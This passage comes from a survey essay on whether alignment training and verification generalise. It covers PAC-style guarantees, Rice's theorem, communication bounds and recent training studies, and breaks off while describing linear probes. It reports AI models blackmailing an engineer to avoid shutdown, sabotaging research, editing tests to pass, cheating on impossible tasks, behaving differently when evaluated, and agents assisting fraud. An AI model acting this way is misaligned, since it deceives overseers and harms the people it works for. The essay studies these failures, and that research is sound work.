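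Wentworth worries that developers might not find out how strong the pressure is until too late, because the failures he has in mind look like success at first. Developers could get an early estimate by planting known flaws in the supervision of a series of increasingly capable models and recording how much supervision each model needs before it stops exploiting them. Practical methods have a good chance of keeping up if that amount rises slowly, but the case for theory becomes much stronger if it rises steeply. Even a slow rise would be weak evidence about a system that can tell when developers are testing it.

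## What can be proved about alignment in general?

A developer who tests a coding agent on some requirements also wants to know how it will do on requirements nobody thought to test. *Alignment via Generalization* treats predicting this as a statistical problem. It builds on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory of how many random examples a learner needs before it can be confident of doing well on new examples from the same source. Ordinary PAC learning takes one loss function and one source of examples as given, so it can't show that a low loss is what people wanted.

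The paper's extension, Aligned-PAC learning, replaces the single loss with a population of requirements, T. Each requirement has a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of situations in which it applies, and a threshold τ, the highest acceptable average loss. For a coding agent, one requirement might be to leave test files alone. The loss would be 1 when the agent edits a test and 0 otherwise, the situations would be tasks with a failing test, and the threshold might be 0.01. The aim is to find a model h that minimises

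P( average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ ), for a requirement (ℓ, D, τ) drawn at random from T

This is the chance that the model violates a randomly chosen requirement. It differs from an average loss because doing very well on one requirement can't make up for failing another. The paper's example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Model A might predict human steering on wide roads slightly better than model B but be far worse at avoiding rare hazards. A could still have the lower average loss, because hazards seldom come up. Under Aligned-PAC, avoiding hazards is a separate requirement that designers can weight as heavily as they like, however rare hazards are on real roads.

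### Measuring the gap

A tester now has to sample requirements first and then situations. Sample complexity is the total number of examples needed, and proxy complexity is the number of fresh requirements needed. For example, a million more tasks with failing tests would reveal a lot about whether the agent edits tests, but they wouldn't show whether it leaks passwords.

For most of its results on testing, the paper replaces pass or fail with a smoother penalty, the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold. An agent with an average loss of 0.31 and a threshold of 0.01 has a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09. The misalignment gap is the average penalty over the whole population of requirements minus the average over those used in training. A large gap means that training results make the agent look more aligned than it is. A small gap is reassuring only if the training penalty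 is also small, since an agent that fails every requirement equally badly has no gap.

The paper's first theorem covers a simple way to estimate the gap. The estimate will be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the tester uses

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² fresh requirements and k = 1/ε examples of each, both rounded up

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 3,506 and k is 10. The tester also makes 3,506 random draws from the training requirements, with 10 new examples each time, which brings the total to 70,120 examples. The theorem holds for models of any size or design, so in that respect it is a general analysis tool.

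With an accuracy of 0.1, the tester couldn't reliably tell a perfect agent from one that met every training requirement but exceeded the thresholds of all other requirements by 0.3, because the second agent's gap would be only 0.09. An accuracy of 0.01 would take 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples.

Using few examples per requirement also biases the estimate upward. Suppose an agent fails at some task exactly half the time and the threshold is 0.5, so the true penalty is zero. A tester who tries two examples sees two failures a quarter of the time. The measured loss is then 1, which exceeds the threshold by 0.5, and squaring that excess gives a penalty of 0.25. Any other result gives a penalty of zero, so the expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. With k examples it is 1/(8k), or 0.0125 when k is 10. Testing more requirements doesn't remove this error, because the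 penalty can't fall below zero, so lucky samples can't offset unlucky ones.

The paper's multilevel estimator deals with the bias more efficiently. It scores many requirements on one example each, estimates how the average would change with two examples, four, eight and so on, and adds these corrections to the first average. In the case above, one example gives an expected penalty of 0.125 and two give 0.0625, so the first correction is −0.0625. Later corrections vary less from one requirement to the next, so the tester can estimate them from fewer requirements.

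The number of examples then grows in proportion to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and the paper proves that no method can beat this rate in the worst case. But with the sample sizes used in the proof, the multilevel method needs about 4 million examples when ε is 0.1, and it needs fewer examples than the simple method only when ε is below about 0.0015.

A tester who only wants a certificate needs far less testing. Suppose a model exceeds its threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 10% of requirements. If the tester draws 60 requirements and tries 35 examples of each, 2,100 in all, this model has at most a 5% chance of passing every one. But an agent allowed to edit tests in 1% of tasks could edit them in 11% and stay within that margin. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises the number of examples to about 208,000. The certificate also applies only to a model fixed before testing, so anyone who adjusts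 a model after seeing the results needs fresh tests. If a developer submitted 100 different bad models, up to five could be expected to pass.

### Training on many requirements

The paper's training method, proxy-boosting, is closer to an engineering tool. It first gives every training requirement equal weight and trains a model to minimise the weighted average loss. It then tests that model on fresh examples, gives more weight to the requirements the model violated most, and trains another. After many rounds, it keeps all the models and picks one at random for each task.

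The paper proves that, with high probability, this collection meets every training requirement on average, though a single model in it might not. The proof assumes that some model can meet almost every requirement in the population by a margin of γ, and that training always gets within ξ of the best possible weighted loss, where ξ < γ. With 100 requirements, γ = 0.2, ξ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the paper's bound is 24,355 rounds, each with its own training run. Fewer rounds might be enough in practice, but nobody could afford anywhere near that many with a large language model.

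Even if a suitable model exists, developers may not know how to find it. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) count about 33 years between the theorem that neural networks can represent any continuous function and the release of ChatGPT.

The training theorem also covers only the requirements used in training. The paper leaves open how many of these a learner must meet before it will probably meet unseen ones, and its whole approach depends on the answer. For a finite set H of possible models, when the tester knows each loss exactly, a standard bound is ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²) requirements. A network with 70 billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 1.12 trillion possible settings, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the bound is about 39 trillion requirements. Real networks generalise from much less data than such bounds suggest.

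### What the guarantee leaves out

All these results depend on the chosen population of requirements. If 900 out of 1,000 requirements concern code style, an agent could violate all the others and have a violation rate of only 10%. People would struggle to write hundreds of thousands of distinct requirements, so the paper suggests that an AI agent could generate them, but warns that the generator and the model under test might have the same blind spots.

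The situations matter as much as the requirements. Results from small Python projects guarantee nothing about an agent that manages a bank's servers. The certificate needs only random samples, whereas the 2ε bound needs a proxy that is accurate for every option a system can reach. But the certificate gives little protection against a disastrous exception too rare to appear in the samples.

The guarantee fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation, because the mathematics relies on evaluation examples coming from the same distribution as the situations that matter. An agent that leaves test files alone only when it detects an evaluation can pass all 60 requirements and edit test files freely afterwards. Adding more evaluations that the agent can recognise wouldn't reveal this.

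### Rice's theorem

Testing on samples always leaves some chance of error, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted verification that never passes an unsafe system. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, limits what any such procedure can do. It concerns behavioural properties, which depend only on what a program does for each input. Never sending the command to delete the customer database is a behavioural property, but having fewer than 100 lines of code is not. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

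The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any given program will send the delete command. For any program A, we could write a new program that first runs A in isolation, so that A itself can't reach the database, and then sends the delete command. The new program sends the command if and only if A stops. Checking the new program would therefore show whether A stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do for every program. A similar construction works for any other behavioural property that only some programs have.

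This rules out a checker that accepts any program as input, always gives an answer and never makes a mistake. Giving up any one of these requirements makes a checker possible. The compilers for many programming languages reject every program that they can't show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run without those errors. Developers could build a safety checker on the same principle, and it would meet Bostrom and Yudkowsky's condition because it would never pass an unsafe system. But a checker that rejects everything also meets that condition, so a strict checker would help in practice only if it accepted some systems capable enough to be useful.

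### Building systems that people can check

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies Rice's theorem to AI. Even if we already have a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input, no algorithm can determine for every AI model whether all its outputs will satisfy the judge. The paper illustrates this with a model that runs a proposed verifier on its own code. The model produces an unacceptable output if the verifier classifies it as aligned and behaves well if the verifier classifies it as misaligned, so the verifier is wrong in both cases.

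Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state a computer can be in. Melo and colleagues reply to this objection that the check would take a much larger computer, which would itself need to be checked by an even larger one. An ordinary neural network is easier to check because it performs a fixed number of calculations and always stops. If its input has L bits, a tester could use the judge to check the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs. But there are about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible 32-character prompts, at 8 bits per character, which is too many to test.

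Their less demanding solution is to run the judge while the system is in use and replace every output it rejects with one it is sure to accept. For any model that always stops, this guarantees that all outputs satisfy the judge, whatever the model's objective. Writing the judge is still difficult, and they acknowledge that this is the main obstacle. If the judge is a test suite, a lookup table of the test answers will pass the filter.

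Agents are harder to filter because they run a model in a loop. In an earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that a loop might never end, and that a judge that checks single outputs doesn't automatically cover a series of actions. They propose a step limit, or a built-in counter that forces the system into one of about 32 final states, few enough for experts to examine individually. They concede that making alignment decidable this way doesn't make a system aligned.

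A broader proposal is to build AI from components with proven properties, using only operations that preserve those properties. This is easy when the property is that the system always stops, because a network that always stops will still do so after another layer is added. Honesty is harder to preserve. One component might report test results accurately and another might choose which results to pass on, and together they could mislead the user. Rice's theorem therefore does not rule out provably aligned systems, but nobody has yet found components that combine safely for most of what people want from AI.

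### Systems that rewrite themselves

In 2014 MIRI wanted a guarantee that a program able to rewrite itself would stay stable. A preprint by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that such a guarantee is impossible for a general system.

Gumbau Mezquita first applies Rice's theorem to systems with an unlimited range of inputs, then considers restricting AI to finite systems that stop. A developer can in principle check any one of these, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide for every logical statement whether it holds in all finite systems, whatever their size. The proof resembles the one for Rice's theorem. A statement can describe program A running until it stops, and some finite system will fit that description only if A actually stops. Gumbau Mezquita thinks this matters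 because a system that modifies itself could turn into any of these finite systems. Limiting the system's memory leaves a finite number of possibilities, but still far too many to check.

He then proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system currently certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after its next modification. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and he doesn't count such a system as general.

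The conclusion goes further than the proof, which covers only a single algorithm that must work for every self-modifying system. A particular system could keep changing its behaviour and remain safe if it made only changes that were proved to preserve safety, provided that its definition of safety was right. Gumbau Mezquita regards such methods as sacrifices, in which either the system loses some freedom to change, the checks can take unlimited time, or the guarantee stops being exact. A system that required proofs would have to reject some safe changes, but the theorem doesn't show how much useful ability it would lose.

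He also argues that a second AI system can't supervise the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and need auditing. This is a serious problem if the supervisor has to work everything out itself, but a less serious one if the first system must supply a proof, because a small, simple program can check a proof it could never have found.

### The cost of reaching agreement

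Some barriers would remain even if people could inspect a system perfectly, because the system would still have to learn what they want. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) examines how long people and capable AI systems would take to coordinate. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives lower bounds on the communication required.

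The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Every objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is real. They exchange honest messages about the scores they expect and update their beliefs correctly. They agree when, with probability above 1 − δ, any two agents' expected scores for every objective differ by at most ε. For instance, if ε is 0.05 and a user expects a software patch to score 0.9 while the coding agent expects 0.6, they have to keep exchanging messages until their expected scores differ by at most 0.05.

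Nayebi proves that with M objectives and N agents, any method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε) in the worst case. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and going from 2 agents to 20 multiplies it by 100. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, but growth in proportion to M is not much of a barrier in itself, since the minimum for a thousand objectives is only a thousand times the minimum for one. The minimum grows exponentially if the number of objectives does, for example if every possible state needs its own objective. If Millidge is right that language models learn much of what people value from ordinary text, they will also have received many of the necessary bits before anyone starts to align them.

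The number of states, D, is a bigger problem. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states. Nayebi proves a minimum for one broad class of methods, in which the agents first work out a shared set of initial beliefs and no single message can change anyone's beliefs too abruptly. The minimum is proportional to M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. If the agents share those beliefs from the start, ν is zero and the term containing D disappears. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that such agents can agree after a number of messages that doesn't depend on D.

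Agreement is always possible for ideally rational agents, and Nayebi gives a procedure for reaching it. For agents with limited computing power, the guarantee requires an impractical amount of computation. With two agents, one objective, shared initial beliefs and a very loose standard of agreement, the formula gives roughly 10 to the power of 19 trillion basic operations. That number is sure to be enough for one particular procedure, but it doesn't rule out the agents agreeing much faster in some other way.

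Nayebi proves a minimum number of samples for procedures that rely on random sampling. If the agents' beliefs differ only about a one-in-a-million event, they need on the order of a million samples to find the difference. From this and the result about D, Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in any large space of states. It does follow that testers with limited samples will miss some rare states, like the lookup table that random checks would probably overlook. But whether a system will find and exploit those states depends on its abilities and aims, which the theorem doesn't cover. Before the agents receive any private information, a difference in beliefs this small can hardly change an average score between 0 and 1. The result matters most when the objective gives rare disasters extra weight, which Nayebi says the framework allows.

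Nayebi assumes that agents are honest and reason ideally. Real agents would presumably find agreement harder, which makes the lower limits more convincing and the reassuring results less so. For example, a system that misreported its expectations could appear to agree with its users while pursuing something else.

Full agreement may also be more than alignment requires. A coding agent that asks before deleting anything doesn't need to know which files its user wants to keep. Nayebi recommends aligning systems to a small set of widely accepted objectives and focusing tests on the situations where failure would be most dangerous. In related work, Nayebi proposes such a set for corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. This resembles Arbital's advice to look for safety properties with simple cores. Developers would still have to work out which situations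 are most dangerous, and for a general system, some of those will be ones nobody has foreseen.

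## Do training methods for alignment carry over to new situations?

Since nobody can yet prove that a large language model is aligned, developers train it to behave well in some situations and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to others. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text and gains most of its knowledge. Developers then fine-tune this base model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers or actions, and training makes those that receive a high reward more likely. The reward may come from human feedback or automated tests.

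Developers can use any of these stages as a tool for alignment. In recent experiments, the effects often spread well beyond the training examples, but not always in the way developers wanted.

### From conversation to action

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly as agents in fictional dilemmas, and that some blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this behaviour in Claude 4, then Anthropic's newest model family, mainly to a gap in its safety training. The great majority of that training used conversations and human feedback, with no examples of an agent using tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it didn't prevent the blackmail. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that current alignment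 methods have this weakness in general.

Kutasov and colleagues think that when Claude's safety training had no relevant examples, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

The obvious fix was to train the model on similar dilemmas. The researchers generated scenarios in which an agent could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent refrained. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these lowered its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on transcripts in which the agent also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three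 times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

Despite this apparent success, training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. It fixes individual cases, and the dilemmas used for training can no longer serve as a reliable test.

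Their best training set resembled the tests much less. In these conversations, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model trained on the advice also did better on the broader audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

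The released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments with Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

Training on chat advice can therefore improve what an agent does with tools, which is transfer to a new format. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that this training would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. A coding agent might give excellent advice about professional honesty and still learn to edit tests if doing so kept earning it points.

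### Narrow training with broad effects

Bad behaviour can also spread from a narrow set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to many questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced this result and extended it to wrong advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, the researchers generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, more so than training on insecure code had. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because reviewers are more likely to miss them.

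None of these examples told the model to behave badly in general, yet training it to give bad car advice also made it behave badly on other subjects. The training transferred strongly, but an engineer also needs to control what transfers. This result shows that developers can infer little about a model's behaviour from the subject of its training data.

### Good behaviour can spread too

If narrow training can make a model broadly worse, it might also make one broadly better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations that called for these traits across 12 fields. In one conversation, a user has lost the data for a lab report due in 45 minutes. Each training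 conversation came with criteria for grading the answer.

These conversations made up 5% of the model's RL training, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then ran both models on 53 other tests of alignment, safety and usefulness in health. The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model was significantly worse on three tests. It improved on a test of deceptive tool use, even though the extra training did not teach good behaviour with tools.

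In a narrower experiment with more striking results, the researchers restricted the extra 5% to conversations about health and tested the model on other subjects. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1. That is a large gain from conversations about health, but 0.40 is still too low for a developer to rely on the model.

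The reward seems to have caused the improvement. Rewarding the chosen traits improved the model's results on seven of ten representative tests, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same varied conversations led to no significant improvement on any of them.

Part of the gain came from the model becoming more cautious. The share of requests it refused, at least in part, rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But caution doesn't explain the whole gain, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that neither model had refused.

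It also scored 4.7 percentage points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test. Ren and colleagues found that many safety scores rise with capability, so some of the average gain may have come from the model's greater capability. Greater capability alone wouldn't explain why it cheated less on tasks that no honest program can pass.

The tests may also be more like the training than they look. A test for deception and a conversation about truthful medical advice could both depend on the same tendency towards honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this as part of their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies influence many kinds of aligned behaviour. Across a range of OpenAI models, one combination of the alignment scores accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15–21% expected by chance. In Ren and colleagues' study, the figure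 for capability benchmarks was about 71%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but it suggests that alignment scores share a much weaker common factor than capability scores do.

### Why training spreads, and whether anyone can predict it

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that training changes which persona the model adopts. A base model learns to imitate many personas from its pretraining text, and later training selects one to be the assistant. Training on careless or malicious answers could then favour a careless or malicious persona, which would behave badly on other subjects too. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite evidence that some patterns in a model's internal activity correspond to such personas, and that strengthening these patterns makes misaligned answers more common.

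*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment that earlier training added. It examines this by comparing three versions of an open coding model: the base model, the finished assistant, and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. If erosion were the whole explanation, fine-tuning on almost anything would do similar damage.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found some support for both views. They studied 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy and power-seeking, in two versions of the small model Qwen3.5-9B and in the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They raised one trait at a time and measured how the other 23 changed. To raise a trait, they told the model to show it, put eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 50 examples, or used RL. Another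 AI model scored the answers. The median effect on the other traits was about a quarter as large as the effect on the chosen trait.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on examples that targeted no trait still changed its traits, by about half as much as a typical side effect. Across the training runs, the average change moved the model back towards its base version, which fits the erosion account. But erosion doesn't explain why the results also depended on which trait the researchers targeted, or why training on health improved behaviour on other subjects in Jagadeesh and colleagues' study.

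Hunter and colleagues then tried several ways of forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning. They scored each forecast by its rank correlation with the actual results, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average side effect of training the model on other traits | 0.58 |
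| RL for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions | about 0.35 |
| How the corresponding traits vary together in people | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of trait B on trait A | 0.18 |

The best way to predict how a set of examples would affect a new model was to run the experiment on other models and assume that the new one would react similarly. This is a modest example of an analysis tool that transfers to new models, and it worked across a considerable difference in size. But it means developers learn what a set of examples will do mostly by trying it. Even though Claude Opus 5.5 could read the definitions and test questions, its predictions were less accurate than a forecast that ignored which trait the researchers were training.

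Some side effects would have surprised a careful developer. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations on the researchers' scale. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient raised its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. A developer can't reliably find such links by training for the harmful trait and seeing what else changes, because the effect of training one trait on another poorly predicted the effect in the opposite direction.

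Hunter and colleagues tried each combination only once, and some of the traits overlap in meaning. Their examples also contained hints of other traits, so some of the spread may come from the wording. A better forecasting method may exist, but nobody yet has the equivalent of a scaling law for predicting side effects.

### Giving a model its motives early

A model can learn different goals from the same training examples. If a coding agent repairs the program in every example and all the tests then pass, the examples are equally consistent with the goal of producing working software and the goal of passing tests. Alignment midtraining is meant to settle in advance which goal the model learns. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, developers train the base model on documents that describe how an AI system behaves and why, hoping that the model will generalize from later examples in line with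 those documents.

Alignment training can carry over to new situations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave models documents about different "model specs", which are descriptions of the behaviour a developer wants. The same fine-tuning could then lead the models to adopt different values, depending on the spec. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a small Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

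OpenAI's attempt used a model about the size of o4-mini and 340 million tokens of documents, and its effect faded in realistic tests. In chat tests, both the aligned and the misaligned documents improved average results compared with no documents. This may mean that the documents mainly made the topic of alignment more prominent in the model. Anthropic's method may have done better because OpenAI's documents described fictional scenarios, or because OpenAI's later training included no safety training.

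In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what it takes to undo the effect. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. In one set of documents, dispatchers follow the Charter, a list of rules that never mentions price. Under these rules, a crew must have enough skill and fewer than three runs that week, and the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year has priority. In the other set, dispatchers always hire the cheapest crew.

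Suppose two qualified crews bid for a run. One asks for 100 coins and has had two runs this year, while the other asks for 150 and has had none. Under the Charter, the second crew should get the run, but choosing the first would be more profitable. The researchers trained models on one set of documents, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 decisions in which following the Charter and seeking profit led to the same choice. They then tested the models on cases like this one, where the two motives conflict.

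When GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, was midtrained on 190 million tokens, the documents determined which motive the model followed. The model trained on documents about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model then followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

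The fine-tuning data help explain the result, because they favour profit overall. After the replacement, always hiring the cheapest crew matches all 8,192 decisions, while following the Charter matches only 8,028, and training produced the rule that fits best. But both motives also weakened in another version, where 10% of the decisions favoured each motive and the other 80% fitted both, so each rule matched 90% of the data. Developers of commercial models have to expect some conflicting examples, because they can't check every reward in every training task.

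Ordinary conversation didn't reveal the change. Both versions of the Charter model knew the rules and claimed about equally often to prefer them to profit, even though one version usually hired the cheapest crew. This matches Soares's distinction between understanding what people want and pursuing it. Baines and colleagues compare their result with a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to seek rewards. That model took destructive actions to get rewards but looked the same as an ordinary model in chat tests.

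Midtraining also only partly taught rules that the later examples left out. In one experiment, the fine-tuning decisions demonstrated only five of the Charter's seven clauses. The models learned those five perfectly with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53%, but raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 27B only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. This matters for general alignment because developers would most like descriptions to cover situations for which they have no examples.

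The effect also depended on the type of later training. In a newer Gemma model, the Charter documents raised the rate of Charter choices by 34% when followed by fine-tuning, but by only 8% when followed by RL without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word but still hired the cheapest crew.

Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in a simple invented world, and companies may have better methods than the published ones. But Baines and colleagues found a similar weakness in a second setting, an imaginary version of the Python programming language. As fine-tuning taught the models four of the language's rules, they became less likely to follow four other rules that they had seen only in documents.

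### Does alignment survive later training?

A developer may also want to know whether a finished model stays aligned after further training. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one that had gone through RL for good traits and one that had gone through no RL. Both became worse at health tasks, with scores on one health test falling by 0.31 for the RL model and 0.35 for the other. On questions about the models' goals and preferences, the RL model's score fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other.

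The training for good traits may have limited the spread of the damage. But any long period of RL might have made the model harder to change, so the comparison can't show that those particular traits were responsible. Anthropic has had AI agents develop alignment training, but did not test whether the gains last through extensive RL on other tasks.

These results don't really conflict with those from the invented trading world. In both cases, later examples largely decided the model's behaviour on the kind of task they covered. RL for good traits seems to have protected behaviour on subjects the later examples didn't cover, while the examples that followed midtraining covered the same decisions it was meant to guide. A coding agent probably resembles the midtraining case, because its developers keep training it to pass tests long after they have taught it what good software is.

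### From tests to real use

In all these studies, the models may have recognised some of the tests. Kutasov and colleagues used models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenarios, so the pretraining data could not have included reports of them. The models might still have recognised a scenario as artificial.

Jagadeesh and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by basing 16 of their 53 tests on privacy-protected data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model with the extra training did better on 14 of these 16 tests, and the average gain across the 16 was 3.6 percentage points. The average gain across all 53 tests was 9.1 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The difference could mean that the model recognised some of the artificial tests as tests, or that real conversations left less room for improvement. In either case,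 the smaller figure is probably a better guide to what users would notice, though it is less informative about agents that work alone for hours.

There is less evidence about more capable models. Anthropic has applied the methods of Kutasov and colleagues to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and observed improvements, but most of the controlled experiments used its small and medium-sized models. The researchers say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. In the trading experiments, the sensitivity to conflicting examples persisted as models grew from 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters.

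New failures have also appeared since Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the original tests of AI agents. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four among the most advanced models, in which agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. These case studies show that a perfect score on one set of dilemmas is weak evidence about the next set, though they can't show how common such behaviour is or whether it is increasing.

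The results are evidence against the strongest form of the view that skills carry over to new situations but alignment does not. Rewarding good answers about health reduced cheating in code without anyone having to list the ways to cheat. That makes the method closer to a general engineering tool than the read-only test files or the growing list of forbidden shortcuts. But a developer would have had to run all 53 tests to find out which would improve and which three would get significantly worse.

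## Do tools for inspecting models carry over to new situations?

If developers could see what a model was trying to do, they wouldn't need to run 53 tests after every change in training. Analysis tools are meant to show this, and range from simple questionnaires to methods for reading a model's internal state.

### Asking a model what it would do

A questionnaire describes a situation and asks the model how it would act, usually by choosing from a short list. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* puts ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, two of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues compared with capability, in this group. According to the paper, anyone who uses the answers to predict an agent's conduct makes two assumptions:

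- **Scaffold-generalisation:** the model's answers match what it does inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information, gives it tools and carries out its commands.
- **Situation-generalisation:** its conduct in some situations is a good guide to its conduct in the other real situations that matter.

A coding agent could violate either assumption. It might say in a chat that it would never edit a test, then edit one when it has access to the files. Or it might leave tests alone in small projects and edit them in large ones.

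The paper concentrates on scaffolds, which it argues researchers have neglected. In one of its examples, a model at an AI company learns that a new version will replace it tomorrow. A model answering the questionnaire is told this outright, told that it could secretly copy itself, and asked whether it would. An agent in the same position would find the news in a stream of office messages, among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It would have to work out on its own what the news meant and that it could copy itself. It would also act through a series of commands, seeing the result of each before choosing the next, and the scaffold might give it a memory and prompt it to plan.

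The paper gives direct evidence that models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents, even when nobody uses a trick to get around their training. A less relevant result is that one simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. This shows that scaffolds change what a model can do, but not whether they change what it is inclined to do. The paper calls its case preliminary and treats the question as open. Training experiments have given mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues improved agents' conduct by training a model to give good advice, but Baines and colleagues found that chat answers didn't reveal a large change in behaviour.

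The paper also proposes checking such tests by training models to have a known bad tendency, placing them in various scaffolds and seeing whether the tests detect the tendency.

Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but OpenAI reports that this became less reliable for GPT-6 Astra. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal computations to try to avoid depending on what it writes.

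### Linear probes

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A linear probe turns an activation into a single score. To build one that detects deception, researchers follow four steps:

1. They collect responses from the model and label each one honest or deceptive.
2. They run the model on these responses and record its activations at one layer.
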